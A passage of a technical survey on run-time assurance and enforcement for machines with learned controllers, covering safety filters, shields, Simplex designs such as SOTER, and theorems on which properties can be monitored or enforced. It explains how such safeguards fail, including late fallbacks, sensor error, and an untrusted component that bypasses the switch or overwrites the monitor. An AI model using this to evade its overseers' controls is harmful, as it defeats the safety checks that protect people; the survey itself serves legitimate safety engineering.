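With a small γ, the filter brakes gently from far away, and with a large γ, it intervenes later. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, value this tunability because filters that work directly with a safe set typically intervene only at its boundary. Their method turns such a set into a barrier function and gives the designer one parameter to control how aggressively the filter intervenes.

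Hobbs and colleagues attribute chatter to switching and say that filters eliminate it, whereas Jäger and colleagues list it as a drawback of filters. The braking example suggests that whether a filter chatters depends on its tuning. With γ = 1, the filter moves from no intervention to full braking over 28 m. With γ = 50, it would do so over 0.56 m, which is less than the car travels between two readings, so the filter would behave much like a switch. The proof for the barrier condition also assumes that the filter adjusts the command continuously, so a filter that acts every tenth of a second needs an extra margin, as the switching rule did.

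Most of the design work goes into h. The gap alone does not work, for much the same reason that the formula "gap above zero" made a poor monitor. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the command, so the filter has nothing to adjust. More seriously, the quadratic program may have no solution, because the safety condition can conflict with the actuators' limits. On a wet road, for example, the condition may require braking at 5 m/s² when the tyres can deliver only 3. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests for linear systems that certify in advance a region where a solution always exists.

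### Shields for finite-state systems

When a system has finitely many states and actions, a computer can work out every safe action before the system starts. The result is a shield, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a way to constrain the untrusted controller by rejecting or modifying its actions without necessarily replacing it. Maderbacher and colleagues note that the methods come from model checking and game theory. In the game, the controller chooses actions and the environment determines which of the possible outcomes occurs.

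The computation starts with all states that satisfy the safety property. It removes every state in which each available action could lead outside the set, then repeats this with the smaller set until nothing changes. Each remaining state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set whatever the environment does, and the shield permits exactly the actions that do this.

Suppose a warehouse robot must never run out of charge away from its charger, and each step uses one unit of charge, whether the robot moves or waits. The computation first removes the states in which the robot has no charge and is at least one step from the charger. It then removes those in which the robot has one unit and is at least two steps away, and so on. In the remaining states, the robot has at least as many units of charge as steps back to the charger. If it has four units and is three steps away, it may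 wait or return, but the shield blocks it from moving further away.

The three mechanisms treat the same dangerous command differently. Simplex discards it and takes control away from the component. A safety filter replaces it with the nearest command that meets the barrier condition. A shield removes it from the list of options and lets the component choose any other action. A shield therefore needs no separate fallback controller, and for a finite system it restricts the component no more than safety requires. But each variable added to the model multiplies the number of states, so a shield for the car would have to use a coarse grid of gaps and speeds.

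### SOTER and its drones

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues at Berkeley, SRI International and Microsoft built Simplex into a programming language for robots in *SOTER* (2018). They wanted programmers to be able to protect each untrusted part of a robot separately and return control to it safely. Most earlier designs specified only the switch to the fallback.

SOTER uses two nested regions, which its designers call "safe" and "safer". The monitor runs every Δ seconds. It switches to the fallback controller if the system could leave the safe region within 2Δ under any commands at all. It returns control to the untrusted controller only once the system is in the safer region. The programmer has to establish the following:

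- Both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds.
- Under the fallback controller, the system never leaves the safe region.
- From any safe state, the fallback controller eventually brings the system into the safer region and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- From any state in the safer region, no commands can take the system out of the safe region within 2Δ.

The main theorem states that a system that meets these conditions and starts suitably never leaves the safe region. The proof is the induction above with an allowance for delay. If the monitor does not switch at one check, the system is guaranteed to stay safe for 2Δ after that check. If the monitor switches at the next check, Δ later, the fallback still has at least Δ to start running. For the car, looking ahead 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s raises the threshold at 20 m/s from 42.8 m to 45.7 m. The safety proof does not use the third condition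 in the list, which guarantees that the untrusted controller regains control after a switch.

The second condition requires every state in the safe region to be recoverable, so a gap above zero is not enough to define the safe region for a car.

Desai and colleagues built the software for a surveillance drone from three protected modules, one each for route planning, flying between points on the route and the battery. The battery module lands the drone if the charge might not suffice for a landing after the worst possible drain over the next 2Δ. In a test of the flying module, the drone completed a circuit in 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 seconds with the fallback controller alone. The drone could hit obstacles when it used only the untrusted controller.

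In a longer test, the simulated drone flew about 1,500 km in 104 hours between randomly chosen points. Fallback controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, while the untrusted controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. Each time, the monitor had switched to the fallback controller, but the operating system did not run it in time. The crashes do not contradict the theorem, because these delays broke its first condition. Desai and colleagues believed that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would have prevented the crashes, but left that for future work. The tests were also fairly easy, with fixed obstacles at known positions and no wind.

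Later work has focused on faster switching decisions and on perception. Zheng and colleagues describe methods that compute reachable states at run time within a fixed limit on computation, and cite RusTReach, which combines such methods with a learned navigation system. *Synergistic Simplex* extends the architecture from the controller to the learned software that detects obstacles, and lets the learned and safety components exchange information.

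### Proofs with a black box inside

SOTER's designers proved their theorem on paper. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center have proved a similar result in PVS, an interactive theorem prover that checks every step of a proof by computer. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* represents the whole system as a hybrid program, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. They prove a general rule for Simplex that engineers can then apply to a particular machine.

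The rule involves the safety property S, a condition M that the monitor checks at least every τ seconds, and a condition G that the engineer chooses. As long as M holds, the untrusted controller acts. The rule guarantees that S always holds if the engineer proves three statements:

1. At the start, S holds, and M or G holds too.
2. Starting from a safe state, the untrusted controller cannot violate S within τ of a successful check, and if M has become false by then, G is true.
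3. Starting from any state in G, the fallback controller maintains S for as long as it runs.

G serves as the recoverable set, which the untrusted controller must leave intact for the fallback. In an example where a car must stop before a wall, the learned controller appears only as an unknown function with values between zero and a maximum acceleration A, so the proof covers any neural network whose commands stay within these limits. Slagel and colleagues report that they discovered the necessary limit on the time between checks through the proof. The printed formula for the position at which the car must switch subtracts a time from a speed, so it can be right only when A equals 1. This error doesn't affect the general rule.

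*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a sequel by Slagel, White and colleagues, applies the approach to three tasks for unmanned aircraft and adds a rule for returning control. In one task, a fixed-wing aircraft with an unknown controller must stay inside a circular airspace. When it enters an outer warning ring, the fallback turns it to face the centre and then flies it straight there. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance covered between two checks plus twice the turning radius. Suppose the aircraft flies at up to 28 m/s, turns at 0.2 radians per second and is checked every half second. It can cover 14 m between checks, while twice its turning radius is about 280 m. The fallback manoeuvre therefore accounts for almost all of the ring's width, and more frequent checks would hardly reduce it.

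The sequel's rule for regaining the switching condition is weaker than SOTER's. It establishes that some run of the system regains the condition, whereas SOTER requires every run under the fallback controller to reach the safer region.

### What the guarantee rests on

If the system starts in a recoverable state and the assumptions below hold, run-time assurance guarantees that it never violates the safety property, whatever the untrusted component does within its physical limits. This guarantee is stronger than a correct verdict and needs stronger assumptions.

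The physical model must be accurate or err on the side of caution. Hobbs and colleagues state that a significant mismatch between model and reality invalidates the guarantee. On the wet road, where braking deceleration is 3 m/s², a fallback that starts to brake at 42 m hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. Engineers can design for the wet road instead, but the fallback then takes over from the learned controller at 70 m, even in dry weather. Damage can also make the model wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha observe in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a machine's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, and they propose a version that tolerates both physical and software failures.

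The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the state. If the sensor overstates the gap by 2 m, the car can cross the threshold without an intervention, and in the worst case it reaches the obstacle at 4.5 m/s. Adding 2 m to the threshold solves the problem if 2 m is known to be the largest possible error. Desai and colleagues assume that such bounds exist and treat the software that estimates the drone's state as trusted. Almost every proof of this kind relies on trusted state estimation, although in a car with cameras that software may itself be learned. Systems that decide when to switch controllers using a simulation or an anomaly score, without a proof that every reachable state is recoverable, start with a weaker guarantee.

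The 34 crashes in SOTER's simulations show that a correct decision is useless if the fallback starts late. At 20 m/s, every extra tenth of a second before the brakes respond adds about 2.8 m to the gap the car needs. Sha lists timeliness among the properties engineers must verify, along with the simple component's correctness and its protection from the complex one.

The fallback controller has to work from every state that the monitor classifies as recoverable. Maderbacher and colleagues criticise much of the Simplex literature for assuming this, and argue that without formal verification of the fallback all the safety guarantees are lost. According to Hobbs and colleagues, however, the fallback may itself be untrusted if it only generates escape plans and a trusted monitor simulates each plan before the system relies on it. When no new plan passes, the system follows the last one that did.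 A fallback can also cause harm that the safety property does not cover, for instance by braking hard in front of a lorry. The designers of the system that saved the F-16 pilot ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions.

Finally, the untrusted component must have no route to the actuators except through the switch. The switching rule gives no protection if the learned controller can send commands directly to the brakes or the engine, overwrite the monitor's memory, change the threshold or use up the processor time that the fallback needs. Sha's group proposed putting the trusted controller on a separate programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it.

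## The view that the two are one activity

The main reason for treating run-time verification and run-time assurance as one activity is that they overlap. A switching rule has to check a condition before it can take control away from a learned controller, and a monitor that finds a violation can easily do more than report it. Falcone and colleagues describe run-time enforcement, in which a monitor also prevents or corrects violations, as an extension of run-time verification. They add that tools don't always separate verification from enforcement. For example, a verification monitor that detects an error may call an exception handler, which then changes what the program does. Their method can produce either kind of monitor from the same description of a property.

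In the car, the same line of code compares the gap with a threshold whether the result lights a warning lamp or applies the brakes. An engineer who had verified that line for the lamp could reuse it for the brakes with a suitable threshold.

### Competing definitions

In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, Goodloe counts both detecting violations and responding to them as run-time verification. Goodloe also presents the Simplex architecture, the most common design for run-time assurance, as a model pattern for run-time verification. Usage was still mixed in 2026, when *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* described a "runtime verification gate" that admits, modifies or rejects a controller's actions.

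Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, acknowledge that researchers do not agree on what "verification" and "monitoring" mean. Some take verification to be passive and monitoring to imply interaction with the system. Brat and Pai, writing for aviation regulators, use "monitoring" in nearly the opposite way, to mean only observing a running system. For them, verification is monitoring whose response comes from a verification procedure, although they mostly treat "monitoring" and "verification" as synonyms. They take assurance to be monitoring plus at least one function that the monitor triggers, such as recovery, shutdown or an alarm.

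This definition is unusually wide because it includes an alarm. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard written mainly for unmanned aircraft, also requires the monitor to disengage the untrusted function and start a recovery function when it detects that the untrusted function is misbehaving or driving the system to an unsafe state. The definitions differ as follows in how they treat an alarm that a human may ignore.

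| Source | What makes a system run-time assurance | Does such an alarm qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Brat and Pai | Monitoring plus a function that it triggers | Yes |
| Slagel and colleagues | Run-time verification built into a system to guarantee something about the whole | Only if the guarantee holds when nobody responds |
| Hobbs and colleagues | The ability to alter unsafe commands | No |
| ASTM | A monitor that hands control to a recovery function | No |

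The F-16 whose pilot lost consciousness shows why it matters whether a monitor can take control or only warn. Hobbs and colleagues report that a cockpit warning sounded "altitude, altitude" just before the aircraft fell through 11,000 feet. The student pilot's instructor, watching from another aircraft, had already ordered a recovery by radio at 12,500 feet, and he repeated the order at 11,000 and 9,000. The student could not respond to any of them. The automatic system took control at about the time of the instructor's third call. A monitor that only raised an alarm would have met Brat and Pai's definition but would not have kept the aircraft from hitting the ground.

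ASTM's worked example of a ground-collision system treats the pilot as the untrusted function, so a warning to the pilot makes the untrusted function its own fallback. The standard allows a human to act as the recovery function, but that function must be available when the monitor selects it and must keep the aircraft within its limits. A remote operator who takes over after the switch has disconnected a neural network could meet these requirements.

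Brat and Pai's definition has the advantage of covering established aviation systems that only report problems. For example, Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring compares redundant satellite measurements and warns of a faulty GPS signal, and Brat and Pai call it in effect a form of run-time assurance. But their diagram of the architecture is narrower than their definition, because it shows a monitor that disconnects the untrusted function and switches to a trusted one.

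### Two questions behind the names

Much of the disagreement comes from running two questions together. One is whether the run-time layer reports or intervenes. The other is whether its check rests on a formally stated property or on some other evidence, such as a statistical pattern. "Run-time verification" mainly answers the question about evidence, and "run-time assurance" the question about action, so a system can be both, or neither. Each combination exists in practice:

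| | The check rests on a formal property | The check rests on other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **The layer reports** | A Copilot monitor that tests whether a planned manoeuvre keeps two aircraft apart | Engine health monitoring, which looks for early signs of faults in vibration, fuel flow and fan speed |
| **The layer intervenes** | The SOTER drone, which switches to a fallback controller when it could leave its safe region | The display system of an Airbus A300, which reset itself after an implausible reading |

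The Copilot monitor uses a formula that NASA researchers developed for keeping aircraft apart, typically by at least five nautical miles. Its inputs are the relative position of two aircraft and their relative velocity after the planned manoeuvre. Goodloe's group used Copilot's automatic prover to prove several properties of the formula, including that swapping the two aircraft doesn't change the result. These proofs support the specification, but designers decide separately whether the system responds to a negative verdict.

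The Airbus case shows that intervention alone does not amount to assurance. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes how the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a major upset on 12 May 1997 when the display system reset. It had registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, which its designers had considered implausible. The roll was real, and the reset left the pilots without any instruments during the recovery.

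A single system can also combine both kinds of evidence. In Cofer's taxiing demonstration, monitors based on inertial sensors, computer vision and GPS track the aircraft, and a selector continually chooses the one with the highest confidence estimate. Cofer lists both the selector and the manager that orders the aircraft to slow or halt as parts to be generated from formal specifications and proved correct. Such a proof covers the logic that acts on the confidence estimates, but it can't show that the estimates are right.

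### Rushby's run-time certification

An older meaning of "assurance" supports the view that the two are one activity better than loose usage does. Hobbs and colleagues define assurance in general as justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system works as intended. A monitor that only reports can contribute to assurance in this sense.

Rushby argued in 2008 that run-time monitoring could carry part of certification, the judgement that a system's risks are acceptable in the setting where it will operate. The proposal starts from an assurance case, an explicit argument that connects evidence to claims about the system. Part of such a case can take the form of a theorem:

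A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which means that the design S meets the requirement R if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. For the car, S is the switching rule, R is that the car never hits the obstacle, and one assumption is that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² or more. Engineers cannot prove before a journey that the road will be dry, but a monitor can compare the car's actual deceleration with the assumed figure whenever it brakes hard. A violation on a wet road would show that the argument no longer applies, even if there were no obstacle nearby.

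Some assumptions are harder to check. On a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005, a navigation unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure assumed at most one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data. Rushby notes that monitoring this assumption directly would not have been feasible, because a system cannot always identify which of its components are faulty. Instead, a monitor could learn how the software behaves during testing and flag later departures from that behavior.

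Rushby also recommends monitoring safety properties of the system as a whole. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer selected as the healthier of two gave correct commands but could not send them to the pumps. The backup did not start because the computers did not report that both had failed. The low-level requirements were faulty, so a monitor checking the system against them would have found nothing wrong. Monitoring a requirement that the pumps run at least once an hour would have exposed the problem.

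Run-time verification therefore supplies evidence for certification even if control never passes to another controller. Rushby proposes responses ranging from logging an anomaly to starting a recovery, and his paper presents run-time methods as an addition to checks before use. The proposal unites the two activities as sources of confidence. But a log entry improves the case for later flights without protecting the current one, and the F-16 pilot needed a change of control.

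### NASA's centreline-tracking study

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, combines the two in one design, with verification as the sensing part of assurance. As in Cofer's demonstration, a neural network uses a camera to guide a taxiing aircraft, here along a runway in a flight simulator. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a conventional controller steers.

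Before use, a statistical analysis program called SYSAI runs the simulator with different starting positions, times of day and faults. It fits a model to the results and chooses further runs near the boundary between success and failure, where more detail is useful. Engineers then use the boundaries as thresholds in temporal-logic formulas. During taxiing, the monitor R2U2 checks these formulas, and its verdict determines whether the system uses the network's output or a fallback's. The fallback may estimate the position by dead reckoning, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

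The simulations produced three main results:

- **Distance limit:** If a successful run had to stay within 30 feet of the centre line, almost no runs succeeded. With a limit of 40 feet about half did, and with 50 feet all of them. Aircraft that started to the left of the line did much better than those that started to the right.
- **Time of day:** With the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were too dark, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow was visible on the runway.
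- **Dirt on the lens:** A dark spot made no difference in many parts of the image, but it created a high risk of failure in an area near the front wheel.

The result for dirt shows how the parts work together. A conventional algorithm locates the dirt, and the monitor compares its position with SYSAI's map of risky areas to calculate a risk value. If the value exceeds a threshold, temporal formulas check that the problem persists before the switch acts. The network can therefore keep working when the dirt is harmless, which avoids the many false alarms that a rule reacting to every spot would cause.

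*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, extends the design to two networks. The first performs better overall, but the second is less sensitive to dirt, so the switch selects the second when dirt covers certain areas. If neither network meets the requirements, the trusted fallback takes over. To prevent rapid switching, a sample rule in a conference version of the study selects the second network only if the image has been blurred for ten seconds and that network has been inactive for twenty.

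He and Schumann say that R2U2 provides an assured result that the newly selected network performs safely, although the network is unassured. This claim is too strong. R2U2 can establish that current conditions satisfy a formula, but the link between the formula and safe performance comes from a statistical model of simulated runs. For example, one formula allows taxiing until 2.30 p.m., although the same study reports that performance drops after 2 p.m. At 2.15 p.m. the monitor would correctly report that the time rule holds, even though the network could be unreliable.

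Timing raises a similar problem. One formula in the 2022 study raises an alarm when a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts longer than ten seconds, and another limits the speed to 5 m/s. At that speed, an aircraft with a steady error of 10 degrees moves sideways by

5 × 10 × sin 10° ≈ 8.7 m

before the alarm. An aircraft that started 4 m from the centre line would already have passed the 40-foot (12.2 m) limit. A separate check on the estimated distance might react sooner, but the study contains no proof that every state in which the fallback might take over is recoverable. He and colleagues leave a version suitable for certification to future work. The published results concern the behaviour of the networks and the tracking system in simulation, and neither study reports how often the switch prevented a failure.

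### Detection accuracy and safety

If one term covers both activities, a reader may mistake a detector's accuracy for a safety guarantee. In the braking example, the monitor that compared the gap with the stopping distance was right at both readings, but the car crashed. In a thousand identical approaches, it would be 100% accurate and prevent no collisions.

A safe system can also have a detector that looks inaccurate. The switching rule applies the brakes at a gap of 42 m even if the learned controller was about to brake. Many of its interventions may be unnecessary, but under the stated assumptions the car never hits the obstacle. Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may need to raise more false alarms, and ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate.

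ASTM's definition of coverage keeps detection and recovery apart. Let D_M be the set of operating conditions in which design-time evidence shows that the monitors can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF the set in which such evidence shows that some recovery function can keep the system safe or restore the lost function. The run-time assurance system covers only the conditions that belong to both:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M.

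A detector's accuracy is evidence only about D_M. When the monitor in the braking example outputs false, the car is inside D_M but already outside D_RF.

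## Which properties can be detected and which can be enforced

A monitor may detect a violation that no available intervention can prevent. Computer scientists have worked out when this happens, mostly for security policies on ordinary programs. Their theorems treat the program as a black box, so they also apply to learned components.

### What a mechanism can enforce by halting

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and operating-system file access controls work this way. Such a mechanism observes a single run and has no information about what the program will do next or what it might have done instead.

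Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet for a mechanism of this kind to enforce it. Let P be the policy, Π the set of runs a program can produce, and p a test on a single run.

1. The policy judges each run on its own: P(Π) holds exactly when p(σ) holds for every run σ in Π. This excludes rules about information flow. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done with a different secret, and the mechanism never sees that other run.
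2. No later step can repair a violation: if ¬p(τ) for a finite run τ, then ¬p(τσ) for every continuation σ. The program might stop right after τ, so the mechanism cannot let τ pass in the hope of a repair.
3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps: if ¬p(σ), then ¬p(σ[..i]) for some i, where σ[..i] stands for the first i steps of σ. Otherwise the mechanism would never have a reason to terminate the program.

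If a run violates the policy, some finite beginning of it already does, by condition 3, and no continuation of that beginning complies, by condition 2. This is the definition of a safety property, so a mechanism that just watches and halts can enforce only safety properties.

Schneider's standard example is the rule that a program must not send a message after it has read a file, which stops downloaded code from leaking the file's contents. An automaton with two states expresses the rule. In the state "no file read", it accepts every step, and it moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In "file read", it accepts every step except a send, for which it has no transition. The mechanism checks each step against the automaton before the program carries it out, and terminates the program if the automaton has no transition for that step. The definition of "send" has to include every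 way of getting a message out, and Schneider warns that some may be well hidden in the program.

The rule also blocks harmless messages. It is a stricter, enforceable substitute for an information-flow requirement that the mechanism cannot enforce exactly. Designers can always make this kind of substitution, because enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one, but the strictest policy permits no runs at all.

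### Soundness, transparency and edit automata

Two requirements on an enforcer separate useful substitutes from useless ones. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define them for an enforcer that receives a run σ from the program and lets the outside world see a run τ:

- Soundness: p(τ) always holds, so the outside world sees only runs that comply.
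- Transparency: if p(σ) holds, then τ is equivalent to σ, so the enforcer does not change what a compliant program does.

Soundness here refers to the enforcer's output run, whereas a monitor's soundness refers to its verdicts. An enforcer that never lets a car start is sound for the property "never hit an obstacle", but it is not transparent.

In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) define transparency as requiring the enforcer, at each step, to pass on the proposed step unchanged if it keeps the property true. A safe design may not meet this requirement, as the car from the earlier sections shows. Let the property be that the gap exceeds the stopping distance at every reading. At 20 m/s and a gap of 42.5 m, the learned controller proposes holding its speed. The next gap would be 40.5 m, still above the stopping distance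 of 40 m. The switching rule brakes because the current gap is below its 42.8 m threshold, so it is sound but not transparent.

Halting is the crudest intervention, and Ligatti and colleagues studied finer ones. Their edit automaton can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions that it did not attempt. Suppose a policy allows a program to do anything as long as it eventually writes an audit record. A mechanism that can only halt the program cannot enforce this policy, because a run without a record may still acquire one. An edit automaton can enforce it by suppressing the program's actions while signalling to the program that they succeeded, then inserting them all once the record arrives. If the record never arrives, none of the actions take effect, and the resulting empty run counts as compliant.

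Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every "renewal" property, provided that the empty run complies and a computer can decide whether a finite run does. For a renewal property, an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply:

p(σ) ⇔ the set {τ : τ is a finite beginning of σ and p(τ)} is infinite.

All safety properties are renewal properties. So are some liveness properties, such as the audit rule, and some properties that are neither.

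The method fails for the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program that always opens a new resource before closing the previous one complies with this rule, but it always has a resource open after its first step. The automaton would therefore never release the suppressed actions, and its output would be empty even though the run was compliant.

Some properties that are enforceable in theory would need an infeasible amount of memory, according to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018). A more serious limit for machines is that the method assumes an action has the same effect when the enforcer releases it later. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for actions that depend on time, and for an email that the program needs a reply to. It is also false for brakes, because a car moving at 20 m/s travels another 20 m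 before it starts to brake if the enforcer holds back the command for one second.

### The safety-progress classification

The split between safety and liveness is too coarse to show where monitoring and enforcement differ. The safety-progress classification, which Falcone and colleagues extended to finite runs, sorts properties by how many of a compliant run's finite prefixes must also comply. The last two columns of the table show what a monitor with the verdicts true, false and ? can detect, and what an enforcer that can hold back any event can enforce.

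| Class | Beginnings that comply | Example | Monitorable? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | All | The program never sends after a file read | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantee | At least one | The program eventually writes an audit record | Yes | Yes |
| Obligation | Combinations of safety and guarantee | The connection stays encrypted, or an alarm eventually sounds | Yes | Yes |
| Response | Infinitely many | Every request eventually gets an answer | Not this one, but some are | Yes |
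| Persistence | All but finitely many | From some point on, the server refuses no request | Not this one, but some are | No |
| Reactivity | Combinations of response and persistence | If clients make infinitely many requests, the server answers infinitely many | Not this one, but some are | No |

Every safety or guarantee property is also an obligation property, and every obligation property is both a response and a persistence property. The answers in the last three rows are for properties that belong to no smaller class.

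Falcone and colleagues count a property as enforceable if every infinite run that violates it has a longest compliant beginning, which the enforcer can output instead. A server that alternates forever between granting and refusing violates the persistence rule in the table. Every beginning that ends with a grant complies, so there is no longest compliant beginning and the rule is not enforceable. The enforceable properties are exactly the response properties. Khoury and Hallé (2018) note in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* that these are the same as the renewal properties.

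Part of this account of monitorability is wrong. The table follows the usual definition, but Falcone and colleagues also proposed an alternative, which requires that a monitor never give the same verdict to a finite run that complies with the property and one that does not. They claimed that, with the verdicts true, false and ?, exactly the safety and guarantee properties meet this alternative definition. Aceto and colleagues found a counterexample in the property "s happens infinitely often". It is neither a safety nor a guarantee property, but it meets the definition automatically because no finite run can satisfy it, so there is never a compliant finite run to confuse with a violating one.

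The error does not affect the table, because neither the usual definition nor the enforcement result relies on the faulty theorem. However, Aceto and colleagues observe that there is still no generally accepted notion of monitorability, and *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) distinguishes three. A claim that a tool handles "all monitorable properties" therefore means little unless its makers say which definition they use.

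### Events that the enforcer cannot stop

The table assumes an enforcer that can block every event, but an enforcer cannot stop time from passing. Schneider discusses the rule that nobody may wait for a resource for more than a set number of seconds. The deadline makes this a safety property, and a monitor with a clock detects a violation as soon as the time is up. But halting the program does not enforce the rule, because the person is still waiting when the time runs out. If the limit is measured in the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting does enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

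Schneider concludes that there are safety properties that no halting mechanism can enforce. Later accounts often omit this qualification. Falcone and colleagues, and also Khoury and Hallé, credit Schneider with the result that halting can enforce every safety property.

For a moving machine, the qualification matters more than the theorem. Halting the program works if the trace ends with it, but a car's trace consists of gaps and speeds and continues after the software stops. If the software halts at 20 m/s with 42 m to go and nothing else brakes, the car reaches the obstacle in about two seconds. Something has to brake for four seconds to stop it. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep flying it. Schneider saw no impediment to using these mechanisms in safety-critical systems, which is too optimistic for any machine that keeps moving without its software.

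Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built the limit into the theory. They divide events into those that an enforcer can prevent by terminating the system and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Two of their policies show the effect:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units.

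Both rules are safety properties. The enforcer can enforce the login rule by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed, but it can't enforce the delivery rule because it can't prevent ticks. After a request and three ticks, the run still complies, so a transparent enforcer has to let it continue, and the fourth tick then violates the rule.

Basin and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let O be the set of events that the enforcer can only observe. For every run σ that violates the property, there must be an i such that

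σ[..i] does not end with an event in O, and no continuation of σ[..i] complies.

The enforcer can then always act before a violation becomes final. The property is enforceable exactly when it meets this condition, the empty run complies, and a computer can decide which finite runs still have a compliant continuation. A program can test in advance whether a policy written as a finite automaton is enforceable, but this problem, like testing monitorability, is PSPACE-complete. No general test exists for policies written as automata with an unlimited stack.

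Basin's enforcer can only prevent events. An enforcer that could also make the delivery would meet the deadline. Khoury and Hallé therefore distinguish four kinds of event, here with examples for a car:

| Kind of event | Can the enforcer insert it? | Can the enforcer suppress it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | A brake command |
| Insertable | Yes | No | An extra delay before the next command |
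| Suppressible | No | Yes | The driver's answer to a takeover request |
| Observable | No | No | A tick of the clock, a movement of the obstacle |

Run-time assurance depends on insertion. A fallback controller inserts the brake commands that the learned controller failed to give. It cannot insert the driver's answer, so "the driver answers within ten seconds" cannot be enforced, although the deadline makes it possible to monitor.

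Insertion alone isn't enough, because the enforcer may act too late. The controllers that Pinisetty and colleagues consider must produce an output at every step, so the enforcer can't halt or delay and must correct a bad output immediately. This makes some safety properties unenforceable, because a run can reach a dead end, which is a state that still complies but from which every sequence of outputs leads to a violation. For the property "the gap stays above zero", a gap of 30 m at 20 m/s is a dead end.

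Shield synthesis removes dead ends before the system starts, and the recoverable states of the Simplex architecture serve the same purpose for continuous motion. For the warehouse robot, the shield could observe the loss of charge at each step but could not control it.

Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, combine suppression, delay and insertion in a simulated car that must stay more than 10 m behind the car in front. The model, a hybrid automaton, allows acceleration only at distances above 100 m. The car starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s, and a faulty controller sends its commands once a second:

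- At 1 s, the controller asks to accelerate. The enforcer delays the command until 1.29 s, when the distance has grown to 100 m.
- At 5.22 s, the distance falls below 100 m again. The controller sends nothing at that moment, so the enforcer inserts a command to hold the speed.
- At 9 s, the controller asks to accelerate at a distance of 79 m, and the enforcer suppresses the command.
- At about 10.67 s, the enforcer inserts a command to slow down.

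Without the enforcer, the distance falls below 10 m. The enforcer inserts its commands between two of the controller's outputs, so an enforcer that could only edit those outputs would have acted later. The example also assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed of 50 km/h. That speed is another quantity the enforcer can only observe. If the car in front could brake hard, the enforcer would need larger margins.

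### Enforcement as monitoring with a response

Some properties can be detected but not enforced, and others can be enforced but not detected, so enforcement is not always monitoring with a response added, as engineers often describe it. That description is accurate for Schneider's file-reading rule, where the enforcer can stop every relevant step and a halted program does no harm.

Some properties are monitorable but not enforceable. The waiting-time rule is one, and Falcone and colleagues give another that does not involve a clock. It requires that a server never answer without a request, and that it eventually start granting requests and never refuse one again. An answer without a request violates the property permanently, and one can occur after any finite run, so the property is monitorable. It isn't enforceable, even by an enforcer that can hold back everything, because the server may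 alternate between grants and refusals forever.

Conversely, "every request eventually gets an answer" is enforceable but not monitorable. The enforcer of Falcone and colleagues stores each request and everything that follows it, then releases them when the answer arrives, so it needs no verdict. This guarantee is useful for a database that can keep a transaction private until it is complete, but not for a car that asks its driver to take over, because the enforcer would have to hide the request from the driver until the driver had answered it.

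Even when a property is both monitorable and enforceable, an enforcer has to act earlier than a monitor does. A monitor can read an event after it has happened and still give a correct verdict. An enforcer has to intercept the event beforehand, or act early enough to compensate for events it cannot intercept. Adding a response to an existing monitor can therefore require moving it elsewhere in the system and changing the condition it checks.

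### From detection to enforcement

Before relying on an enforcer, a designer has to establish more than that the monitor's verdicts are correct:

- which events the enforcer can insert, suppress or only observe, from its actual place in the system;
- that in every state the enforcer permits, some available action keeps the property true, whatever the other events do;
- that this action takes effect before the last chance to prevent a violation has passed;
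- that the machine still satisfies the property after the intervention, including when its software has stopped;
- which compliant behaviour the enforcer will change, and whether the system remains useful.

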